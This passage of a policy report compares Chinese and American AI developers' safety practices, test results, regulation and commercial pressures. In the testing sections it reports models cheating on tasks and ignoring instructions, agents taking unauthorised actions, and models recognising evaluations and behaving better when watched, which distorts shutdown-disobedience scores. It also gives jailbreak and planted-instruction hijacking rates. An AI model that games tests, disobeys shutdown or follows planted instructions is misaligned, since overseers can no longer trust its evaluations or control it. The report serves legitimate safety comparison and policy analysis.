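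Public silence is easier to explain by the risk of speaking out. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese state media attacked the idea. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted experts who saw it as an attempt to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributed it to an "ulterior motive" of keeping market dominance. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reported that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount". A Chinese engineer who asked for a slowdown would be taking a position that state media treat as hostile.

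The risk an engineer takes by speaking up depends heavily on what they say. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Chinese officials dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, yet Xi Jinping called in July for faster progress on safeguards against loss of control. Concordia AI operates from Beijing and publishes unflattering safety scores for Chinese models. Asking for better safeguards therefore seems fairly safe, while calling for a slowdown looks riskier. Accusing one's own employer of recklessness may be riskier still, and a company that thinks the state should set standards might not see why the employee raised the issue.

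The most direct test would be to give staff in both countries the same anonymous survey. The institute suggests that at least 70% of employees should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. But employees who are afraid may not trust a promise of anonymity.

Social scientists use list experiments to estimate how many people hold a view without any of them having to admit it. At Alder's Chinese rival, half the staff would see four harmless statements and report only how many they agreed with. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth, that the company might release a catastrophic model. If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% of staff would share that worry.

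Researchers could also ask other staff the question directly. If only 5% said yes, compared with about 30% in the list experiment, roughly 25% of the workforce would be hiding a worry, which would suggest that they fear the consequences of speaking up. If the list experiment also gave about 5%, it would suggest that few staff were worried. With 400 people in each half of the sample, the margin of error could be around 14 percentage points, so researchers would need to survey several companies together.

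ByteDance may offer a simpler comparison. Its new safety department is hiring in China and California, so people in both countries will do similar work for the same employer. If staff in California raise more concerns about the same models, it becomes more likely that staff in China say less because speaking out is riskier there, although people who choose to work in California may already hold different views.

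## What tests of the models show

If a company's safety work has any effect, its models should refuse dangerous requests more reliably and be harder to misuse. Testers in China, the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore have examined models since 2025, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have done best in most comparisons. Part of that lead may come from the test setup, because testers often left the American models' filters on and ran the Chinese models without any.

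### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from many developers on the same benchmarks. Each model gets two scores in each risk area. The capability score measures how well the model can do things that could help cause harm, such as finding flaws in software. The safety score measures how well it refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to get around its safeguards. A risk index combines the two scores, and models that are very capable and poorly protected get the worst results.

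Concordia AI published the first results in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. They cover 15 developers up to the third quarter of 2025 and four risk areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

| Models | Risk index over the previous year |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) and GPT (OpenAI) | Low in all four areas throughout |
| DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba) and MiniMax | Rose early, then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry |
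| Grok (xAI) | Rose sharply for loss of control |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | Rose steeply for biology |

Only the Claude and GPT models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, while a fifth of all models scored below 60. Almost all models had weak biological safeguards. On one of the two biology benchmarks, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Honesty scores were also low, with only four models above 80. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control because a dishonest model might misrepresent what it can do or intends to do.

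These results are fairly good evidence in favour of Anthropic and OpenAI, since a Beijing organisation has no obvious reason to flatter them. They are also evidence against a simple ranking by country, because Grok was getting worse on loss of control while three Chinese model families were improving on the other risks. Open-weight models scored about the same on safety as closed ones, except in biology, where they did notably worse.

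In May 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Version 2.0 of the monitor, covering 47 models and five risk areas, came out on 19 July at the Shanghai AI conference. By August the risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from the new method. The company trends in the table predate every Chinese model that governments tested in 2026.

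### What the American and British governments found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested Chinese models since 2025. In its first comparison, that September, it tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

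CAISI's work has a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary announced the DeepSeek results by declaring that "American AI dominates". The gap between 94% and 8% is too large for presentation to explain, but the results are over a year old and describe models that DeepSeek has since replaced.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which CAISI completed on 8 July:

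- Hijacking: none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 also seemed to hold out longer against automated attacks than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American ones.
- Malicious cyber requests: it refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak.
- Building exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw): it never refused in ten long practical tasks.
- Sensitive biology questions: it answered fewer than the other Chinese models, but far more than the American models, and in more detail.

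A single label such as "safe" or "unsafe" does not easily fit both the second and third results. A customer who saw only the refusal test would think GLM-5.2 was well protected against misuse by hackers. That test also used only 30 requests, so one answer changes the score by about three percentage points. If a model complied with 3 of the 30, its true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

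Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed a similar weakness later that month, when its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to break into.

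The American and British governments have also estimated how far Chinese models trail the frontier. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and similar at cyberattacks to Claude Opus 4.6 from February. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its narrower cyber tasks. This lag of four to eight months matters for the safety comparison because testers were usually comparing models of different strength.

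### Four tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights afterwards. In December it was still the newest Chinese model in NIST's list of CAISI publications. Other organisations have also examined it.

Most tests of GLM-5.3 measured what it can do. In an assessment of 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. The security research firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed 3 at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

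Irregular's separate tests of behaviour are more relevant to loss of control. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it cheating on tasks. Agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had also taken unauthorised actions in the British institute's tests, so the problem is not specific to Chinese models. The two findings come from different tests, so they can't show which company's models break rules more often.

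In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a rival product and argues for tighter control of such models, so independent replication would be useful. But CAISI had already found that the previous version of GLM never refused to build exploits, which makes the result easier to believe.

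### CAICT's tests of coding models

Chinese government testers have also found serious weaknesses. In July 2025, CAICT assessed 15 open-source coding models. According to ChinAI, nine were from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek.

| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

According to AI Safety in China, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attacks on their safeguards. When CAICT asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

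CAICT tested no American models in this round, so these figures can't be compared with CAISI's. They also can't be used to rank Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, because CAICT published most of its results without names and tested more than four times as many models from Alibaba as from DeepSeek. But CAICT, a Chinese state body, found similar weaknesses in models from the same companies, which makes CAISI's findings harder to dismiss as propaganda.

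CAICT's tests may soon overlap more with American ones. According to Concordia AI, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark in February 2026. But the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. Its first results of the year were for agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

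### Models that notice the test

Relying on any of these scores means assuming that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety testing laboratory in Singapore, reported that this assumption was becoming less true of Chinese models. Using a test that Anthropic originally developed, it put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months the models went from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% for recognising the test. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

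A model's ability to recognise tests can distort its safety score. Suppose testers compare Alder's model Heron with Wren, a Chinese rival's model, by counting how often each disobeys an order to shut down. Both behave well when they recognise a test, but Heron recognises tests far more often. Heron could therefore score better even if both models disobey equally often when they don't recognise a test.

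| Model | Recognises the test | Disobeys if it does | Disobeys if it does not | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 80% | 1% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Wren | 10% | 1% | 15% | 13.6% |

Heron appears almost three times as safe. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, it would disobey more often than Wren.

Nobody knows how large this effect is for actual models. A model may recognise that a scenario is artificial and behave as it would have anyway. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by writers of the International AI Safety Report, says that some models do adjust their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation, but that the practical consequences are unclear. The effect probably matters most in tests of deception or resistance to shutdown. Refusal rates may be less affected, because a request for help with a weapon is dangerous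 whether or not it comes from a tester.

Until early 2026, American models recognised tests much more often than Chinese ones, so earlier comparisons of behaviour may have favoured the American companies. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score of any frontier model in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, but it also scored nearly 80% for test awareness. As Chinese models get better at recognising tests, their safety scores could improve even if the models become no safer. A company that reported falling rates of deception would therefore need to show that test awareness had not risen at the same time.

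### Weaker models can look safer

Any measure that combines safety with capability will favour models that can't do much. Suppose a simple index multiplies a model's capability at cyberattacks, out of 100, by the share of dangerous requests it answers. (Concordia AI's index is more elaborate.) One model, Heron, has a capability of 80 and answers 10% of the requests, so its index is 8. Another, Wren, has a capability of 20 and answers 30%, so its index is 6. Wren looks safer, although Heron's developer has done far more to protect its model. If Wren's capability reaches 60 a year later and its developer changes nothing about its refusals, its index rises to 18.

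Chinese models were months behind American ones, which limited the harm they could do. That risk may now be rising, as Z.ai's newest model has twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code. A company that relied on being behind would see its risk rise quickly once it caught up. Start-ups that are reassured by the harmless record of similar American models also overlook that those models had filters and account checks.

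Lower capability can't explain the results of refusal tests, though. A less capable model should give less useful detail about biology, but GLM-5.2 gave more than the American models in CAISI's test. A difference in filters is an obvious possible explanation.

### Filters on one side only

CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own machines, with their developers' refusal training but no added filters. It used the American models through the cloud, with their filters on or off depending on what it was measuring.

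| Test | Chinese models | Added filters on Chinese models | Added filters on American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026, capability | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | Off |
| CAISI, July 2026, safeguards and hijacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | None | On |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026, cyberattacks | Kimi K3 | Unclear | Off |

The capability figures are therefore reasonably comparable, but the safeguard figures compare a Chinese model without added safeguards to an American model with them. CAISI acknowledges that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results. In Concordia AI's November 2026 test, a DeepSeek model did behave much better with the provider's filters than without them.

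Testing one model with a safety filter and another without one can reverse their ranking. Suppose a model called Heron is trained in a way that makes it refuse 80% of dangerous requests, and a filter catches 90% of the rest, so 2% get through. Another model, Wren, refuses 90% because of its training, but the testers run it without a filter, so 10% get through. Wren's developer trained its model better, but Wren's score is five times worse.

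CAISI's method is defensible because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 but not Claude, and so would actually face a Chinese model without filters and an American one with them. CAISI's figures even understate the danger from open weights, since it left the trained refusals in place and a criminal could remove them. But it is a mistake to use these figures to judge how carefully each company trained its model.

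### What a fair comparison would need

The right set-up depends on what the comparison is for.

| To find out | Run the open-weight model | Run the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What a criminal could use | From its weights, ideally with refusals removed | As the public gets it, filters on |
| How well the developer trained it | From its weights, no filters | With filters off |
| How safe the ordinary service is | On the developer's own service | As the public gets it, filters on |

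Outsiders can do the first and the third on their own. The second needs the American company's help, because only the company can switch off its filters. CAISI had that help but used it to measure capability. Repeating the safeguard tests on the same unfiltered versions would show how much of the American lead comes from training. DeepSeek's new rule requires it to test candidates for open release without its hosted filters, and those results would supply the Chinese half of the comparison if the company published them.

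A fair test would also compare models of similar strength. CAISI's safeguard tests included Claude Opus 4.6, which CAISI had found about as good at cyberattacks as GLM-5.2. That makes it a better match than the newer and much stronger Opus 4.8. Every model would need the same questions, languages and computing budget, and testers would have to report how often each model detected that it was being tested. Prompts can matter too, since GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out one that Z.ai had supplied. GLM-5.2 also scored 21% on an exploit benchmark in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report published six days later, so differences of a few points between reports mean very little.

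### Does the order of the companies survive?

Anthropic and OpenAI would probably still rank highest with every filter switched off. They lead in tests by a Beijing organisation and an American government body, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave them the highest grades for company practices. Their lead over DeepSeek's 2025 models was so wide that filters and test awareness are unlikely to explain all of it. The size of their lead without filters is unknown and could be much smaller, especially over Z.ai.

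The order below them is much less certain. GLM-5.2 looked like the safest of the Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested in July, but its successor was out by the end of August, with far stronger abilities and, according to Anthropic, weak safeguards. Concordia AI saw improvement at DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax in 2025, before their current models came out. xAI is the American company most likely to fall behind Chinese ones in a fair test, given how quickly Grok's risk from loss of control was rising, although that result is also from 2025. Most of these companies release a new model every few months, so a ranking would have to name the versions tested and might be out of date before anyone used it to choose a supplier.

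## The laws and markets that reward or punish caution

A Chinese company needs government approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public. An American company generally doesn't, although the federal government has shown that it can hold back a release. California has also required the largest developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks since January 2026. China's approval process is stricter than the American state laws, but it deals mostly with content. The state laws address severe risks directly but require little more than disclosure. Companies in both countries have strong commercial reasons to release early.

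### How a Chinese service gets approved

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers almost every public chatbot.

A company starts with the authorities in its own province. As Nathan Labenz describes the process on Cognitive Revolution, the company gives officials access to the product, often just an API key, and they run their own tests. If they approve, the national CAC does its own review. If either level objects, the company has to fix the problem before it can launch.

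The company also tests its model against the national standard. Under the 2024 technical document behind that standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot change the subject whenever politics comes up.

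The CAC's public list of approved services had 302 entries at the end of 2024. An app that calls an approved model needs only a simpler local registration. Labenz noticed that some new model releases don't appear on the list, and couldn't establish how big an update must be to require a full review. A much more capable model could therefore reach the public after a lighter check, through a service the CAC approved a year earlier.

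Much of the supervision is informal. Labenz gathered that companies were in touch with regulators at least weekly, and some staff perhaps daily. Companies can also object to proposed rules. An early draft of the 2023 measures required accurate output. Companies explained that nobody could guarantee it, and the final text requires only effective steps to improve accuracy.

The government has slowed the industry before. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie on 16 March 2023 but could not open it to the public until 31 August, after the measures took effect. This fits Labenz's account of about six months when officials held up launches while they wrote the rules. Delays since then seem to have been rare. The 2023 pause is good evidence that Beijing will make its companies wait, but officials were probably worried mainly about what chatbots might say, since models at the time could do little serious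 harm.

### Ethics committees and Xi's warnings

The approval process applies to products, but newer rules cover research. On 2 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued measures on AI ethics review. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees that review projects before they proceed, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase. An institution can pay an outside service centre to do the review. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts, and the same centre can't do both reviews for one project.

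The general research-ethics rules of 2023 suggest what counts as high-risk. Their list for expert review includes three kinds of AI work: systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. A frontier model fits the list most easily because it can influence what people think. The list doesn't mention help with weapons or hacking. The detailed standards for reviewers had not yet come out in the spring, so the committees could turn out to be a real check or mostly paperwork.

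Xi Jinping has also begun to express more concern about AI. On 8 July 2026 he told the country's scientists that it was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China, in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), interprets this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Nine days later, at the Shanghai AI conference, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

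It is less clear what Xi meant by "controllable." Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, writes that the word has long been a stock term in Chinese AI policy and has sometimes meant state control of the technology. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with content. But Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control, and Sheehan notes that the Chinese wording is the standard phrase for humanity's control over AI as a whole. The speech therefore covers the severe risk of humans losing control of AI, even if it also covers other things. Officials and researchers can now quote Xi when they ask for money or rules, and that may matter more than exactly what he meant.

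### How much of this concerns severe risks

| Chinese rule or document | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures and the national standard | Measures binding on public services | Political and illegal content, discrimination, privacy |
| Rules on AI companions | Binding since July 2026 | Emotional dependence, protection of children |
| Ethics review measures | Binding since 2026 | Depends on standards still to come |
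| Draft cybercrime law | Draft of January 2026 | Includes reporting the bulk generation of malicious code |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | Broad, including open-source misuse and loss of control |

The governance framework covers severe risks most fully but binds companies least. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the framework's second version, which a national standards committee published in September 2025. China Daily reported that a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in a commentary on the CAC's website, described the framework's aims as guarding national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. A third version followed in September 2026, the same month that Concordia AI reported the regulator flagging loss of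 control and biological risks.

The regulators are thus paying more attention to severe risks, but the legal duties have changed much less. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group told DigiChina that China for now puts only "modest requirements on foundation models". A comprehensive AI law is on the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government has published no draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

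### What American states require

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they launch a new frontier model.

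The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
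| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Safety frameworks are therefore no longer purely voluntary for the largest American developers. California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework. But companies still choose their own thresholds, and the risk of a fine gives them a reason to promise less. California can fine Alder for launching Heron if Alder's framework says it will delay any model that can break into a bank's network, but probably not if the framework says only that Alder will "consider appropriate measures".

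The fines are also small. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. Bad publicity would hurt more than a fine. Companies also can't be sure these laws will last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

### Washington's control over releases

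In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

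China's process is secretive in places, but a company at least knows which office to apply to and which standard to test against. The American process is harder to plan for. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. A developer can't easily build safeguards that would satisfy officials if it doesn't know what they are testing. Anthropic had the highest grade on the AI Safety Index and still went 19 days without its best products.

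### Lawsuits

American companies also face pressure from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month, so such cases may well speed up protections for ordinary users. Seven more suits against the company followed in November.

Lawsuits are a weaker defence against catastrophe, because a court can't take more from a company than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a model that helps someone cause $500 billion of damage. The company could pay at most a tenth of that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the disaster than if the damage were $50 billion.

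Antitrust law can also discourage caution. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. The claim may fail, since saying the same thing in public is not necessarily an agreement, but it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the joint slowdown that several leaders say they would support. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Chinese companies probably face less of this risk when they coordinate on safety, because a government think tank convenes them.

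### Revenue and customers

The figures below come from different years, so they show each company's situation better than they show who is ahead.

| Company | Revenue | Funding or listing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Nasdaq, November 2026 |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion in 2025 | Filed confidential papers for a listing, June 2026 |
| Alibaba | 996 billion yuan in the year to March 2025, of which 118 billion from cloud services | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |
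| Z.ai | 312 million yuan in 2024 | Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Not public | Raised about 105.5 billion yuan in autumn 2026 |

Anthropic can afford safety research but not a long halt in sales. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to its securities filing of 2 November. Those commitments equal around 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so it needs each new model to sell quickly. OpenAI is also preparing to answer to public shareholders.

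Business customers can push AI companies to be more cautious. In autumn 2025, Anthropic earned about 80% of its revenue from businesses, while OpenAI earned about 70% of its revenue from consumers. A bank that builds a service on Claude can ask for test results and contract terms that someone paying $20 a month can't. But the bank mainly wants to know whether the model will leak its data or mislead its customers, and has little commercial reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen. Satisfying customers therefore overlaps only partly with preventing severe harm. The overlap is greatest for cyberattacks and agents that ignore instructions.

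Z.ai has far less room for caution. It lost 2.96 billion yuan in 2024, more than nine times its revenue, and now has to show shareholders that it can grow. Alibaba has a large business to fall back on and a reputation to protect. It also gains when people use its free Qwen models on its cloud.

DeepSeek is an unusual case. Graylin and colleagues report that it has no conventional business model and that its valuation rests on its brand as a national champion and on the expectation of state support. If that's right, Beijing's goodwill matters more to DeepSeek than any customer does. DeepSeek would then benefit from being careful about the dangers that concern officials, and its caution would change as those concerns do.

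A stock listing could make an AI company more cautious, or quieter about risks. A listed company has to tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Its lawyers may respond by asking for better testing or asking researchers to write less down.

### Computing limits and free models

Chinese developers are short of computing power because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading international ones. Several people at the labs argued that the shortage harms safety because a lab with too few chips will test less thoroughly.

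They have an obvious interest in saying so, because they want the chips. The argument is also stronger for some tests than for others. Letting an agent spend many hours attacking a simulated network takes a lot of computing power, but running a few thousand questions through a finished model takes very little compared with training it. A chip shortage might explain why a company skips the long tests, but it can't explain why most releases come with no published safety result at all.

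The shortage also makes giving models away more attractive. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines, so Moonshot still gains users, including abroad, though it earns less from them directly.

Users abroad matter to Chinese labs because customers at home pay little for text models. Graylin reports that foreign demand now drives the labs' growth. Low prices help attract these users. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access* gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's price as $3.48 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $50 for Claude Fable 5. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that cheap, open models also underpin China's diplomacy. If a Chinese company withheld a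 strong model's weights, it would therefore lose users and the state would lose some influence, whereas an American company that keeps its weights private protects its income.

Foreign governments can close that market to Chinese companies. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. The complaint was that Moonshot had copied American models by training on their outputs, so better safety tests would not have addressed it. Z.ai has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025. Chinese companies would have a stronger reason to publish safety results if doing so won them access to customers or chips, which it has not done so far.

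### Is setting standards the state's job?

Chinese companies may publish so little about safety because the government already sets the standards, tests services against them and talks to the companies every week. A company that published its own framework would be doing the government's job, and might seem to imply that the government had done it badly. On this view, American companies publish because nobody else sets the rules, and a Chinese company's silence is weak evidence of how careful it is or how safe its models are.

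Labenz offers this as a best guess, and it fits what he and other visitors heard. It works as a defence only if the state covers severe risks, its rules apply to published weights, and companies comply.

China's binding rules cover severe risks poorly. The standard for approving services starts with political content, the ethics measures still lack detail, and the governance framework is only guidance. China has capable testers, but Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can legally demand a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect approval. If a company relies on the government to address biological weapons or loss of control, those risks may go unaddressed.

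The gap is wider for published weights. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, and exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to that public. DeepSeek and Alibaba run public services, so officials will often have seen some version of the model, but they review it as part of a service with filters, which people abroad who download the weights don't get.

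Some officials and researchers seem comfortable with this because they think they could contain a dangerous model inside China. They could order cloud companies to stop running it and, Labenz suggests, even find an unregistered operator by its electricity use. These measures could plausibly work against a large service in Shanghai, but they are less likely to stop one careful criminal, and they would not protect institutions outside China, such as a hospital in Brazil.

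New export rules have begun to cover model weights, though for other reasons. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies and started requiring companies to register certain transfers abroad (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI systems writing malicious software on their own. But it promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, and the controls would not apply to technology that is already public. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). That would be quick for a close review of what a model can do. Stricter rules may follow, since the Jamestown Foundation expects Beijing might sort open models into tiers by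 risk (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*).

Compliance is the strongest part of the argument. A company that fails the CAC's review can't launch, and the government has shown in other industries, such as private tutoring, that it will suddenly destroy a business model. Graylin found that developers follow the rules even though they consider them burdensome. But this only shows that they comply with rules the state enforces. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks and didn't. If they had thought this was the government's job, they could have declined to sign.

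The government also seems to think companies shouldn't leave everything to it. Its think tank, CAICT, pointed companies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. Under the ethics measures, a company's own committee, or a centre it hires, reviews a project first. Companies also help draft the national standards. In practice the government and companies share the work of ensuring safety, so companies are partly responsible for gaps in the rules.

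### The charge of passivity

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index called deferring entirely to the government "complete passivity". The best reply is that a rule from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) binds every AI service offered to the public, including the careless ones, while a company can rewrite its own promises whenever they become inconvenient. The same reviewers described the American companies' weakened pledges to pause as a "moving goalpost", so Chinese companies might fairly ask why they should make similar pledges.

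The reply is persuasive about discrimination, fraud and the protection of children, where Chinese law imposes extensive requirements on companies. It mostly fails on severe risks, because the choice there is often between a weak promise and no rule at all. A customer could at least learn from Alder's loose framework which dangers Alder tests for.

### What DeepSeek's policy changes

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December is direct evidence that a Chinese company can set out its own rules for severe risks. It covers severe risks and published model weights, the two areas where the state's rules are thinnest.

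The state may also have influenced the policy. DeepSeek's "AI science and technology ethics committee" seems to closely resemble the committee that the April measures require, and its minimum of seven members matches the minimum in the 2023 ethics rules. DeepSeek appears to have given a committee it needed anyway power over the release of weights. The timing is also consistent with state influence. Xi spoke about loss of control in July, the regulator flagged it in September, DeepSeek registered its open releases in October and the policy appeared in December.

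The argument is still plausible in a weaker form, in which Chinese companies wait for the government to signal that a subject is welcome before they publish. But the file disappeared from DeepSeek's website a day later, which complicates any interpretation. If officials asked for its removal, publishing can indeed be overstepping, and other companies will have noticed. If DeepSeek was only correcting a mistake, Alibaba and Z.ai have lost their best excuse for not publishing their own frameworks.

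## Decisions in which safety delayed or limited a release

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and MiniMax each held back a model or paused training, citing safety. These decisions are useful evidence because each company gave something up, but the delay was usually only a few weeks, and most of the companies had other reasons to wait. The table leaves out restrictions that governments imposed, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June.

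| Company | When | What it held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | A model of the same class went on general sale in June |
| OpenAI | Summer | Training of its newest models | Some runs resumed after two weeks |
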